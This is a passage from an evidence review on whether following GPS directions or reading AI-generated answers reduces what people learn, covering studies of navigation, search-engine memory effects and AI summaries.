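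More accurate assistants would reduce both figures. Matuschak notes that catching GPT-4's mistakes when it translated code between two programming languages required knowing both, and expects a better model to remove that need. But Matuschak expects people will still need knowledge to supervise work on ill-defined problems such as urban planning and public policy, where they often discover what they want only by doing the work.

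### Where the two sides disagree

Critics and defenders of direct answers make different predictions on five points, and researchers can test most of them:

| Disputed point | What critics expect | What defenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Whether following directions stops learning | Drivers who follow turn-by-turn guidance learn less about the layout than those who find their own way | Most drivers would have learned little anyway, or they pick up enough along the way |
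| Whether the effect carries over from places to knowledge | People who receive ready answers form weaker mental models of a subject | Answers contain facts and reasons that "turn left" does not, so people learn from reading them |
| Whether existing skills decay | Experienced people get worse at working unaided after they use AI regularly | Experienced people keep their skills, or rarely need the ones they lose |
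| Whether the form of output matters | Domain maps and hints leave people with more understanding than directive answers | What people do with an output matters more than its form |
| Whether oversight needs the user's own mental model | People who don't understand a domain cannot tell when an AI is wrong about it | Other safeguards, such as independent checks, can catch the errors that users miss |

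## What satellite navigation does to knowledge of places and to navigation skill

Someone who follows turn-by-turn satellite navigation across a new town may learn less about that town than someone who finds their own way. People who follow it for years may also become worse at learning the layout of any new place, even when they navigate without it.

Researchers can measure in an afternoon what people learn about one place, but tracking changes in navigation skill takes months or years, and very few have done it. Most of the evidence about skill comes from comparing people who already use GPS a lot with people who use it less.

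### Learning a place while following directions

In *The Effect of Vehicle Navigation Systems on the Formation of Cognitive Maps*, Burnett and Lee (2005) objected that earlier researchers had people passively watch videos of routes, or tested them so often that they had an unusual reason to learn the area. Burnett and Lee wanted participants who were trying to get somewhere, so they had experienced drivers steer through a simulated neighbourhood with buildings, trees, signs and pedestrians.

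*Smartphones and Cognition* (Wilmer, Sherman and Chein, 2017) describes a study of drivers. Half of them studied a map for as long as they liked and then tried to reach a destination by the most direct route. The other half saw the map for 20 seconds and then followed spoken turn-by-turn directions. Afterwards, all of them looked at screenshots, picked out the scenes they had passed and put them in order. They also sketched a map of their route with as many landmarks as they could remember.

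The drivers who had followed voice guidance recognised fewer scenes and were worse at putting them in order, and their maps were simpler and more fragmented. Their survey knowledge was poor, as critics of turn-by-turn guidance would expect, but their route knowledge was also poor, even though they had just heard every turn.

However, the group without voice instructions had also studied the map for longer, which could explain some of the gap. The comparison is realistic, because drivers with a navigation system have little reason to study a map first, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. Burnett and Lee called their data preliminary.

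In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues compared ways of navigating real streets, in a study described by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. Three groups walked the same six routes. One used a GPS device, another used maps, and the third had no aid, but an experimenter had already guided them along each route once. At each destination, the walkers pointed to where they had started and drew the shape of the route. The GPS group was less accurate at both tasks than the group that had walked the routes before.

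According to Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, the GPS group also walked further and stopped more often than either of the other groups, but reached their destinations just as reliably. Miola and colleagues suggest that people in 2008 may have been less used to GPS devices, which had smaller screens then.

The unaided group walked the route twice, which should improve anyone's sense of where it leads, so they had an advantage unrelated to lacking GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot, like Miola and colleagues, report the deficit in pointing and drawing relative to this group, not to the people with maps. The study is therefore good evidence that a first walk with GPS teaches less than a guided walk followed by an unaided one, but weaker evidence that GPS teaches less than a paper map.

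### Why guidance might get in the way

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might learn less with a navigation device. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding* gives two: users don't decide which way to go, and small screens show only small maps. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, add that people who are listening to instructions may not notice what they pass, and that switching between the device and the street divides their attention.

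An experiment by Gardony and colleagues, which Dahmani and Bohbot discuss, helps separate these explanations. Its navigational aid showed the target's distance and direction but let people choose their own route. Their spatial memory still suffered, so the lack of decisions can't be the only cause. Dahmani and Bohbot nevertheless think that most of the harm from GPS comes from disengagement, because people who follow instructions don't need to pay much attention to their surroundings. By contrast, the compass in the treadmill experiment by Yüksel and colleagues made no clear difference to what students learned. Perhaps an aid does less harm when it requires less attention, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to establish this.

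A phone can also show where streets lie relative to one another, which an unaided walker has to infer. In *Do mobile maps help or hinder?*, a preregistered study, Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant (2026) tested the effect of mobile maps in a real city. Each of the 45 participants navigated both with a mobile map and without any aid on three separate days within a week. With the map, they were better at pointing to places and retracing a route in reverse, but slower to learn landmarks on the first visit. The map made no difference to how well they estimated distances or remembered which way to turn.

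The GPS users in the 2008 study had done badly at pointing, among other tasks. The results may differ partly because that study compared them with people who already knew the routes. But people can also use a phone as a map, as a source of instructions or as both, and a study that calls all of these "GPS use" may combine uses that help with uses that hinder. Ying and colleagues found that the benefit of the map depended on people's navigation ability and the strategies they used.

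### Pooling the studies

Miola and colleagues screened hundreds of papers and found 23 studies of GPS and navigation that met their criteria, with between 13 and 636 participants each. They could obtain usable figures from 18. The table shows their pooled correlations, and the last column converts each one into the gap it would represent between two equally large groups, one using GPS and one not.

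| Outcome | Correlation with GPS use | 95% interval | Equivalent gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 | 0.37 SD lower with GPS |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 | 0.52 SD lower with GPS |
| Wayfinding, such as time or distance to a destination | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 | 0.14 SD higher with GPS, not significant |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. For a correlation of −0.18, that share is about 3%, so nearly all the differences in what people know about a place have to do with something other than GPS. The gap of 0.37 SD means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the person without GPS would know the place better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

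The pooled result for wayfinding is too uncertain to show whether GPS helps or harms it. Most of the nine experiments tested people while they were using GPS, including all six that found it improved performance.

The figure for knowledge of an environment isn't a clean measure of whether guidance reduces learning, because it combines two kinds of study. Of the 11 studies that Miola and colleagues reviewed under this heading, five were correlational, and all five found that heavier GPS use went with poorer results. In four of these, people reported their everyday GPS habits and then took a spatial test, which measured their general ability rather than what they had learned about one town while using guidance. The fifth tracked people's eyes as they explored a virtual town and found that those who looked longest at a GPS-like map learned least, but they may have looked at the map more because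 they were lost.

The other six studies were experiments. In two, people with GPS learned less than the comparison group, in two they did better, and in two there was no difference.

One of the two negative results comes from Ishikawa's 2008 study of walkers. The other comes from an experiment by Münzer and colleagues that showed the trade-off critics describe. People with guidance made fewer mistakes along the route than people with a map or a compass, but learned less about the layout.

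The two positive results are less impressive. In Johansson and colleagues' study, people could still use GPS while estimating directions, so their scores partly reflected the device's help. In Sönmez and Önder's study, GPS users drew more paths on their maps than people who had asked for directions, but did no better on landmarks.

Two of the experiments found no difference. One, which Ishikawa published in 2019, compared GPS with a paper map. The other followed people who used navigation glasses for three months, so it tested their ability more than their knowledge of a place. If we exclude the glasses experiment and the one that allowed GPS in the test, four remain. Two of these found that people learned less with guidance, one found no difference and one found a partial advantage.

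Miola and colleagues rated 11 of the 23 studies at moderate risk of bias and five at high risk. None of the 11 experiments indicated that participants or researchers were unaware of who was in which group. Walkers know whether they are holding a GPS device, but the people who score their maps don't have to. Only seven experiments reported assigning people at random, and only one reported how reliable its measures were. Miola and colleagues add that their checklist was designed for health research and doesn't fit these studies perfectly. Drivers, the most visible users of turn-by-turn guidance, are also poorly represented. *An exploratory real-world wayfinding experiment* notes that earlier researchers mostly tested pedestrians or used virtual environments.

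People probably learn less about the layout of a place when they follow turn-by-turn guidance than when they find their own way. The best experiments mostly support this, and there are plausible reasons for it. However, the loss seems modest, and it may disappear or reverse when people use the phone as a map. It also doesn't apply to people who would not have made the trip without a phone.

People also seem to learn enough to need less guidance on trips they repeat. Topete and colleagues asked 249 students how often they used GPS for journeys they had never made, had made a few times or had made many times. Students reported using turn-by-turn directions less the more familiar a journey was, whether they rated their own sense of direction as good or poor. This supports the defenders' prediction that people learn enough while following directions, at least for everyday purposes. It doesn't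 show that they acquire survey knowledge, because route knowledge is enough for a familiar journey.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Writers most naturally turn to Dahmani and Bohbot's study for evidence that GPS weakens the ability to navigate. It tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. The researchers questioned each driver in detail to estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use, and measured how often they had relied on it in the past month and how dependent on it they felt. The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without GPS.

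People can find an object in these mazes in two ways. With a spatial strategy, they remember where the object lies in relation to landmarks, which helps to form a cognitive map. With a stimulus-response strategy, they learn which movement to make at a particular cue, such as "go left at the pyramids", much like following a phone's directions. Both strategies work while the maze stays the same, so Dahmani and Bohbot changed the mazes to tell the strategies apart.

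In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, in a landscape with mountains, trees, pyramids and a pond. The drivers saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then regrouped the paths into new pairs but left the objects where they were, so a path that had been on the left of its pair might now be on the right. A driver who remembered that the object was slightly to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but one who had learned to go left at the pyramids would choose the wrong path. The drivers took this test twice, and most did better the second time because they had learned from their mistakes.

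The other maze had eight paths. The drivers collected objects from the four open paths, then had to find the remaining objects by visiting only the other four. Once they had mastered this, a wall went up to hide the landmarks. Afterwards they drew the maze from memory and explained how they had solved it.

The table gives the main correlations with hours of GPS use. The right-hand column shows, for the 13 drivers who returned about three years later, how GPS use in between related to changes in their scores. Asterisks mark the results that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as significant.

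| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours (50 drivers) | GPS hours since the first session (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on new pairs, first attempt | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| Score on new pairs, second attempt | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Map drawn from memory | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Use of a spatial strategy | −0.20* | −0.27 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |
| Trials needed to learn the 12-path maze | −0.06 | 0.12 |
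| Errors after the wall hid the landmarks | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Drivers with more GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks, drew poorer maps and made less use of spatial strategies. These associations were weak, however, and many others were absent. Dahmani and Bohbot related three measures of GPS habits to 11 measures of performance in the full group, and nine of the 33 correlations were significant. All nine were in the expected direction, which is unlikely to be chance. But Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a result in that direction to count as significant.

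Drivers with more GPS experience learned both mazes about as quickly as the others. If heavy GPS users depended less on landmarks, they should also have made fewer errors than everyone else when the wall hid the landmarks, but they did not.

The correlations in the follow-up are much larger, but they are estimated from only 13 people, and the interval around −0.68 runs from −0.91 to −0.10. Dahmani and Bohbot hadn't planned a second session when they recruited the drivers, many of whom were students who had since moved away. In the full group, GPS experience correlated with poorer scores on the first attempt at the new pairs but not the second, while over three years it correlated with decline on the second attempt but not the first. Dahmani and Bohbot give reasons why the two attempts might measure different things, but with so few people the change in pattern could equally be noise. The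 results for map drawing are more consistent.

### Which came first

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use weakened the drivers' navigation ability, not that weaker navigators used GPS more. They reason that if poor navigators were using GPS to compensate, heavy users should rate their own sense of direction as worse. But the drivers' ratings had almost no correlation with their lifetime GPS hours (0.07) or with how often they relied on it (−0.01). Among the 13 returning drivers, those who had used GPS most did not report a greater decline in their sense of direction.

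This argument depends on people knowing how well they navigate, and these drivers apparently didn't. Their ratings were unrelated to their performance in the eight-path maze. In the other maze, those who rated themselves highly learned faster but then did worse on the new pairs. A driver with a poor spatial memory might therefore have used GPS heavily for years, perhaps after getting lost a few times, without thinking of himself as a bad navigator. The data from the 13 returning drivers are compatible with almost any correlation between GPS hours and change in self-rating, since the interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98.

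Drivers who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction as worse, with a correlation of −0.58. Dahmani and Bohbot adjusted for these self-ratings, but that can't remove differences in ability that the ratings don't reflect. There may also be a common cause, since people who take little interest in their surroundings might both notice fewer landmarks and be happy to let a phone guide them.

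The paper's title states that habitual GPS use harms spatial memory, but according to its discussion section, readers should avoid strong conclusions because the correlations in the follow-up could be spurious.

### Larger groups

*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) tested for the same link in a sample about 16 times as large. The study recruited American adults online and analysed results from just over 800 (the paper gives both 822 and 817). Participants answered most of Dahmani and Bohbot's questions about reliance on GPS, then played *Sea Hero Quest*, a phone game used to test navigation. In each level, players study a map marked with several checkpoints, then steer a boat to them in order after the map disappears. Shorter routes indicate better navigation. Earlier research found that scores in the game predict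 how well people find their way in real cities.

Reliance on GPS was not significantly associated with performance, and the estimate was close to zero. The researchers calculated that a sample this size had a 98% chance of detecting an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17, which is weaker than any of the significant correlations in Montreal. The test could detect other differences between people, since those who played more video games navigated better. The paper is inconsistent about whether the association with GPS differed between men and women, but any difference was very small.

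Yavuz and colleagues point out that their players began with a map, whereas the Montreal drivers had to work out the layout from inside the maze. The game levels in the study also contained few landmarks, so if GPS mainly makes people less likely to notice what they pass, the harm might not show up in *Sea Hero Quest*. The result is still hard to reconcile with a general decline in navigation ability, since players had to remember a layout and keep track of where they were within it.

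Topete and colleagues found that students who felt more dependent on GPS did worse on a navigation test, with a correlation of −0.34 and an interval from −0.60 to −0.01. All 249 students answered questionnaires, but only 61 took the test. They followed set routes through a virtual campus, learned where eight buildings stood, pointed from each building to the others and then placed all eight on a blank map.

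The students' scores were not significantly related to how often they used turn-by-turn directions (−0.23), and were unrelated to using GPS to plan a route or check traffic. If following directions weakened people's ability to navigate, use should predict poor navigation at least as well as feeling dependent on GPS does. People who know they get lost easily can be expected to feel dependent. But with only 61 students, the study could easily have missed a real effect of turn-by-turn directions. Topete and colleagues note that both explanations could be true at once, if people who lack confidence use GPS more, practise less and then have even less reason to be confident.

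Older drivers are informative because most learned to find their way long before satellite navigation. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, studied 895 people who averaged 71 years of age and about 49 years of driving experience. Around 82% used GPS. More frequent users rated their own ability to find their way as worse, but they did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. Drivers who used GPS even for whole journeys along familiar routes had slightly better average orientation scores than those who never used it, though the difference was not significant.

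GPS users also drove more, about 6,900 miles a year compared with 5,500 for non-users. The researchers think GPS helps people with poor orientation keep driving, and recommend it to older adults for that reason. The data come from one point in time, so they can't show that GPS caused the extra driving. They also can't rule out some loss of skill, because the extra driving might have given users practice that offset it. People with dementia or mild cognitive impairment did not take part.

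Across these studies, GPS use is more consistently associated with how people rate their navigation ability than with how well they navigate. The pooled correlation of −0.25 for sense of direction also rests on self-ratings. Using GPS may make people feel less capable without making them worse at navigating, and people who already feel incapable are more likely to use it.

### What the brain scans show

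Much of the popular belief that GPS damages the brain comes from an experiment reported in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future* (Javadi, Emo and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained 24 people to find their way around Soho in London. The next day, the participants watched ten films of journeys through its streets while in a scanner. For five films, they had to work out which way to turn at each junction to reach a destination, and they were right about 80% of the time. For the other five, the researchers told them which button to press.

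People need the hippocampus, a part of the brain, to form cognitive maps. Javadi and colleagues found that when participants were finding their own way, activity in the rear of the right hippocampus rose as they entered a street with more onward routes than the last one and fell if it had fewer. The researchers found no such relationship when participants were following instructions. At unexpected detours, activity at the front of the brain increased with the number of possible routes, but only when participants had to replan for themselves.

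The car website The Truth About Cars, in *Study* (2017), reported that people using navigation had no additional activity in these areas, and suggested that this might be a case of "if you don't use it, you lose it". Popular Science's headline, *Navigating with GPS is making our brains lazy*, makes an equally strong claim, although the article itself describes the result more accurately. When people followed instructions, their brain activity no longer matched the layout of the streets, which is different from the hippocampus shutting down.

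The experiment can't show that using GPS causes lasting decline in the brain, because lower activity during a task doesn't imply such a decline. The same 24 people watched both kinds of film on the same occasion, and the researchers measured neither their GPS habits nor any change in their brains over time. The scans are more useful as evidence about how people learn a place. They suggest that people recall the surrounding streets when they have to choose a route and may not when someone else has chosen it, which fits the idea that people learn less when guided because they make fewer decisions.

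Dahmani and Bohbot cite the experiment and suggest that years of GPS use might harm the hippocampus. They did not scan their own drivers' brains, and they call for research on the question.

### Following people over time

Of the 23 studies that Miola and colleagues reviewed, only two retested people after a long interval. One was the Montreal follow-up. The other, by Fajnerová and colleagues, compared people who walked with navigation glasses for about three hours a week over three months with people who had no aid. The glasses had no significant effect on how well people found their way afterwards. This is a better test than any comparison of existing users, but Miola and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high. Participants also used the glasses for only about 40 hours in total, which many drivers would exceed within a year.

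Ishikawa's 2019 study offers some support for the opposite view. According to Topete and colleagues, people who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered the shape of routes less well. This remained true after Ishikawa adjusted for their self-rated sense of direction and for spatial aptitudes such as mental rotation, the ability to picture an object from another angle. Adjusting for a tested aptitude is better than relying on self-ratings alone. But the navigation task had only three trials, so each person's score was unreliable, and participants had chosen how much to use GPS.

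Nobody has yet shown that habitual GPS use weakens the ability to navigate. The Montreal study gives some reason to suspect that heavy users become less attentive to landmarks, but its evidence about change over time comes from 13 people. The much larger study by Yavuz and colleagues suggests that a substantial general decline is unlikely. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign regular drivers to use either spoken directions or only a map for a year, and test how well both groups navigate unfamiliar places without their phones before and after.

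## What looking things up does to memory and understanding

People who follow turn-by-turn guidance probably learn less about the layout of a town than people who find their own way. The case against directive answers assumes that something similar is true of subjects such as mortgages. Psychologists began studying this with computers and search engines, years before AI assistants could write summaries. Their early experiments mostly tested memory for single facts rather than mental models. A few recent experiments come closer to testing mental models, by comparing people who read an AI's summary with people who read web pages on the same topic.

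### Facts that people expect to find again

In one of the four experiments reported in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia statements into a computer. Some believed the computer would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be saved remembered fewer of them. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, summarises the work as finding that people who expected access to information later were worse at recalling it but better at recalling where to find it.

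Psychologists call this the Google effect, although the British Psychological Society noted at the time that the study hadn't involved the internet. It added that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. On that reading, the experiment shows ordinary cognitive offloading, like writing a shopping list. Remembering where to look is often a sensible way to save effort, but it helps only people who realise they need to look.

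Another of the 2011 experiments tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Its 46 participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then named the colour of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in mind. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" than of unrelated words. Sparrow and colleagues took this as a sign that the participants were already thinking of the internet.

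In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment with a much larger sample and found no significant effect. It was one of 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature* that they repeated. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), eight of the 21 replications failed, and the effects were about half the original size on average.

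Sparrow objected that the replication had shown each word several times and asked people to memorise a number once per block instead of before every word. She also thought the computer terms, which dated from 2006, were obsolete. Her full list had included Altavista, Lycos and Netscape. Hesselmann ran the experiment again with a new number before each word, no repeated words and up-to-date terms such as "WLAN" and "Spotify". After hard questions, people took 821 milliseconds on average to name the colour of internet words and 825 for other words. The data were about five times as likely if the effect didn't exist as if it did. Hesselmann tested 117 people but analysed only the 89 aged 44 or under, because the original participants had been undergraduates. This departed from his preregistered plan.

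These failures make it doubtful that a hard question automatically brings the internet to mind, but neither replication tested whether people forget what they expect to find saved. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) describes a later, similar experiment whose result agreed with the 2011 finding. People studied word lists in the same way, but remembered them less accurately when they thought they would have the lists available.

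*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis of 35 comparisons from 22 articles with 30,889 participants in total, describes the average effect as moderate. But the individual effects ranged from 0.85 SD in the opposite direction to 4.38 SD in the expected one. An effect of 4.38 SD would mean that almost everyone in one group outscored almost everyone in the other, which is hard to believe for an effect of using search engines. The comparisons also measured very different things, including recall, brain activity and people's confidence in their own memory, so their average isn't a measure of how much people forget.

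Gong and Yang also report that people who already know more are less susceptible. This seems to conflict with the Bjorks' view that people with some background lose the most when they look up what they could have worked out. The two claims may be compatible, since a person can give up useful practice and still remember more than a beginner.

### When people know that a test is coming

Many people who use an assistant want to learn from it, but most participants in these experiments were not trying to learn. Grinschgl and colleagues ran three experiments, with 172 people each, to test whether intending to learn makes a difference.

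Participants copied an arrangement of pictures of everyday objects, such as food and clothing, from one window on a tablet to another, and could see only one window at a time. They could either memorize several pictures before switching windows or go back to the original more often and memorize one or two each time. Going back more often meant more offloading. To discourage offloading, the researchers made half of the participants in the first experiment wait two seconds each time they reopened the original.

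People who didn't have to wait looked at the original 3.6 times per arrangement, compared with 2.3 times for those who did. They finished in 49 seconds instead of 55, not counting the enforced waits, and were just as accurate. But on a surprise test afterward, they put an average of 5.9 of the 12 pictures back in the right places, while the group that had waited averaged 7.1. The waiting group could have used the delays to rehearse, but the researchers' analysis suggested that most of the difference came from how often people looked.

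In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants about the test in advance. These people looked at the original less often, worked more slowly and remembered more.

The third experiment had no enforced waits. Some participants could again look at the original as often as they liked, while others had to go back to it for every picture, which forced them to offload as much as possible.

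| How people copied | Told about the test? | Seconds per arrangement | Pictures later put in the right place, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they liked | No | 42.6 | 4.7 |
| As they liked | Yes | 45.4 | 5.2 |
| One picture per look | No | 35.4 | 1.8 |
| One picture per look | Yes | 45.4 | 4.2 |

People who had to offload everything and didn't expect a test remembered very little. Those who expected one remembered more than twice as much. Their scores for placing pictures did not differ significantly from those of people who had copied as they liked, but they were somewhat worse at recognising which pictures they had seen.

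So heavy use of an aid doesn't rule out learning. Someone who asks an assistant about mortgages and means to understand the answer may retain much of it. But people who were forced to offload took ten seconds longer per arrangement if they knew about the test, which cancelled the time that offloading had saved. The warning made no significant difference to people who could copy as they liked, unlike in the second experiment, and Grinschgl and colleagues can only speculate about why.

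Deliberate users of an assistant are also in a harder position than these students, who knew what the test would cover. A borrower, for example, gets no warning that exit fees will matter in two years. Everyone in the copying task had to handle every picture, whereas a person can act on the first line of an assistant's reply and skip the rest.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

People who don't notice that they have learned little have no reason to make that extra effort. Frank Keil, one of the two psychologists who described the illusion of explanatory depth, later asked whether searching the internet makes it worse. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil had some people search the internet for explanations, such as how a zip works, while others did without it. Everyone then rated how well they could explain answers to questions on unrelated subjects,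 without looking anything up. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

The searchers couldn't have learned the answers from their searches, because they rated themselves on different subjects from the ones they had looked up. Reading a good explanation didn't account for the difference either. In one of the nine experiments, the comparison group received the same text that the searchers would find, and the searchers still rated themselves higher. The illusion appeared even when the searches found no answer. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for understanding of their own.

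Adrian Ward took this further in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021). People who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions were more confident in their own memory than people who had answered unaided. They also wrongly predicted that they would know more on a later test without the internet. This is close to the evidence needed to support the case against directive answers, since it shows people misjudging how they will do without the tool.

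Both papers are about search engines, however, and their findings weaken the case for web search as the healthy alternative to a chatbot. In the experiment with identical text, people who searched for the explanation overrated themselves compared with people who were handed it. A chatbot user does a bit of both, typing a question and then receiving finished prose. The illusion might be just as strong there, or weaker because the prose obviously comes from something other than the user.

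### AI summaries and web links

Marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun have come closest to testing ready answers against something more like a map. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports their seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They theorize that people learn less deeply from an AI's summary because they no longer have to find and combine sources themselves.

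Hedrih (2026) describes several of the experiments in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people recruited online imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They read about the subject using either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice. Because people who used ChatGPT might have received worse information, the second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same prepared information, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. Participants could each type one query, but it did not affect what they received. A third experiment, on healthy living, kept the platform the same by comparing Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview, a summary that Google places above them.

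Across the experiments, people who read summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought into their advice and felt it was less their own. People who had read web pages wrote longer advice with more original content, and their texts resembled each other less. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 recipients who didn't know where the advice came from rated the advice based on AI searches as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

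The gap remained when the summaries came with live links to web pages. This is discouraging if, like Caulfield, one hopes that links would help turn a chatbot into something closer to a map, at least when the links sit beneath an answer that already looks complete.

Melumad and Yun measured depth through participants' own reports and the advice they wrote. The reports are weak evidence because Fisher and colleagues found that searching online inflates people's sense of what they know, which may partly explain why participants who used web search felt they had learned more. The advice is better evidence, since strangers could tell the difference. But a short, generic text may come from a writer who knows little or from one who made little effort, and Hedrih points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Neither measure tests what people could recall or work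 out later.

People with summaries may also have stopped reading sooner. If so, the experiments show that people learn less from a summary than from web pages when they choose how long to read, which is what matters for everyday use, but they would not show whether ten minutes with a summary teaches less than ten minutes with web pages.

In an earlier experiment, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) gave 91 German university students a fixed 20 minutes to help a fictitious friend decide whether to use sunscreen containing mineral nanoparticles. By random assignment, 47 students used Google and 44 used ChatGPT. They then each wrote a reasoned recommendation without notes or access to what they had read.

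Two raters counted how many of seven relevant points each student made. Some points were conditions that change the advice, such as that the particles may be a risk only if the skin is damaged, that sprays are riskier because people can inhale them, and that a coating could make the particles safer. Students who used Google made 1.87 points on average and those who used ChatGPT made 1.20, a gap of about 0.7 SD. The ChatGPT group found the task easier and reported less effort connecting ideas. That difference statistically accounted for the gap in points, although the analysis was exploratory and relied on students' own ratings.

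Both groups did poorly, since even the Google users missed about five of the seven points. The chatbot also didn't push students towards a single conclusion. Of the 44 who used it, 28 recommended the sunscreen and nine advised against it. Of the 47 who used Google, 24 recommended it and 15 advised against it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Stadler and colleagues ran the study in spring 2023 with GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. ChatGPT may never have mentioned sprays or damaged skin to some of the students, in which case the gap partly reflects what they read and not how well they took it in. The students using ChatGPT may also have finished early and sat out the remaining minutes. Melumad and Yun's second experiment gave both groups the same facts, but it apparently didn't hold the time equal, as Stadler and colleagues did. Each study makes up for the other's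 main weakness, so together they make it fairly likely that people who read an AI's summary have less to say about a topic afterwards than people who read web pages, though they don't show how long the difference lasts.

### How far the analogy with navigation goes

Spoken directions and AI summaries are most alike in the work they remove. A driver who follows spoken directions doesn't choose the turns. Yun says in a New Mexico State University news release that search forces people to "pose queries, compare sources and synthesize", and that an AI summary does all of this for them. The brain scans from Soho suggested that people call the surrounding streets to mind when they have to choose a route. Similarly, someone comparing two web pages that disagree about sunscreen has to think about how the claims fit together.

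But even a short answer can contain a reason, whereas "turn left" contains nothing about the layout of a town. "Fix, because leaving early costs 3%" gives the borrower one piece of the domain map. Unlike a spoken direction, a written answer also stays on the screen, where the reader can go back over it, ask what a word means or request the opposing view. Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* presents Melumad's research as a warning about passive use, not about the technology itself. In Grinschgl's third experiment, the results for students who expected a test suggest that more active users can recover much of what they would otherwise lose, if they are willing to spend the time.

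People also notice a wrong turn sooner than they notice that they have misread a website about mortgages, so doing the work yourself is a less reliable way to learn facts than to learn streets. Sometimes people learn more from a ready-made account. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) describes an experiment by Moraes and colleagues in which people learned more from lecture videos than from searching alone, and did especially well when they combined the two. A lecturer, like an AI, has already selected and organised the material. How much people learn may depend on how well it is organised and whether they still have something to do with it.

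Facts also differ from layouts. A trivia statement is useful or useless by itself, and someone who forgets it can look it up without losing anything else. A layout consists of relations, as does a mental model. Navigation researchers test knowledge of these relations directly by asking people to point to places they can't see. Kieras and Bovair similarly checked whether people found short cuts on a control panel. None of the studies of search and summaries included a comparable test. Stadler and colleagues could have told students afterwards that Paul had eczema, or that he preferred a spray, and asked whether their advice would change. Counting the points that students remembered comes close, but a student can list a point without seeing when it applies.

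Another limitation is that the experiments compared web links with summaries rather than domain maps with directive answers. Links are only the raw material for a domain map, so the people who read them had to do the mapping themselves. The summaries were not always bare directive answers either, since a summary on growing vegetables can hardly avoid offering several suggestions. Melumad and Yun's theory is that the harm comes from receiving a finished synthesis. A domain map from an assistant is also a finished synthesis, so people who merely read it might end up with the same shallow knowledge.

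## What people learn when an AI helps with an unfamiliar task

In two experiments from 2026, researchers randomly assigned people to work on an unfamiliar subject with or without access to a chatbot, then tested everyone without it. In one, programmers who had used the chatbot did much worse than those who had worked without it. In the other, students who had access to it did better than those who didn't, and they were still ahead a week later. Because access was assigned at random, the results don't depend on who likes using AI.

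People mostly had to read in the experiments on summaries, but in these experiments they had a task that the AI could often complete for them.

### Programmers with a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that run several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short pieces of code with it. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could and paid them all the same fee.

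Programmers who had used the assistant scored about 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, while those who had not scored about 65%, a gap of 0.74 SD. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the second figure as 67% in its account of the study, but Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, so 65% is the better figure.

The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But it did help people finish. Four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with it did.

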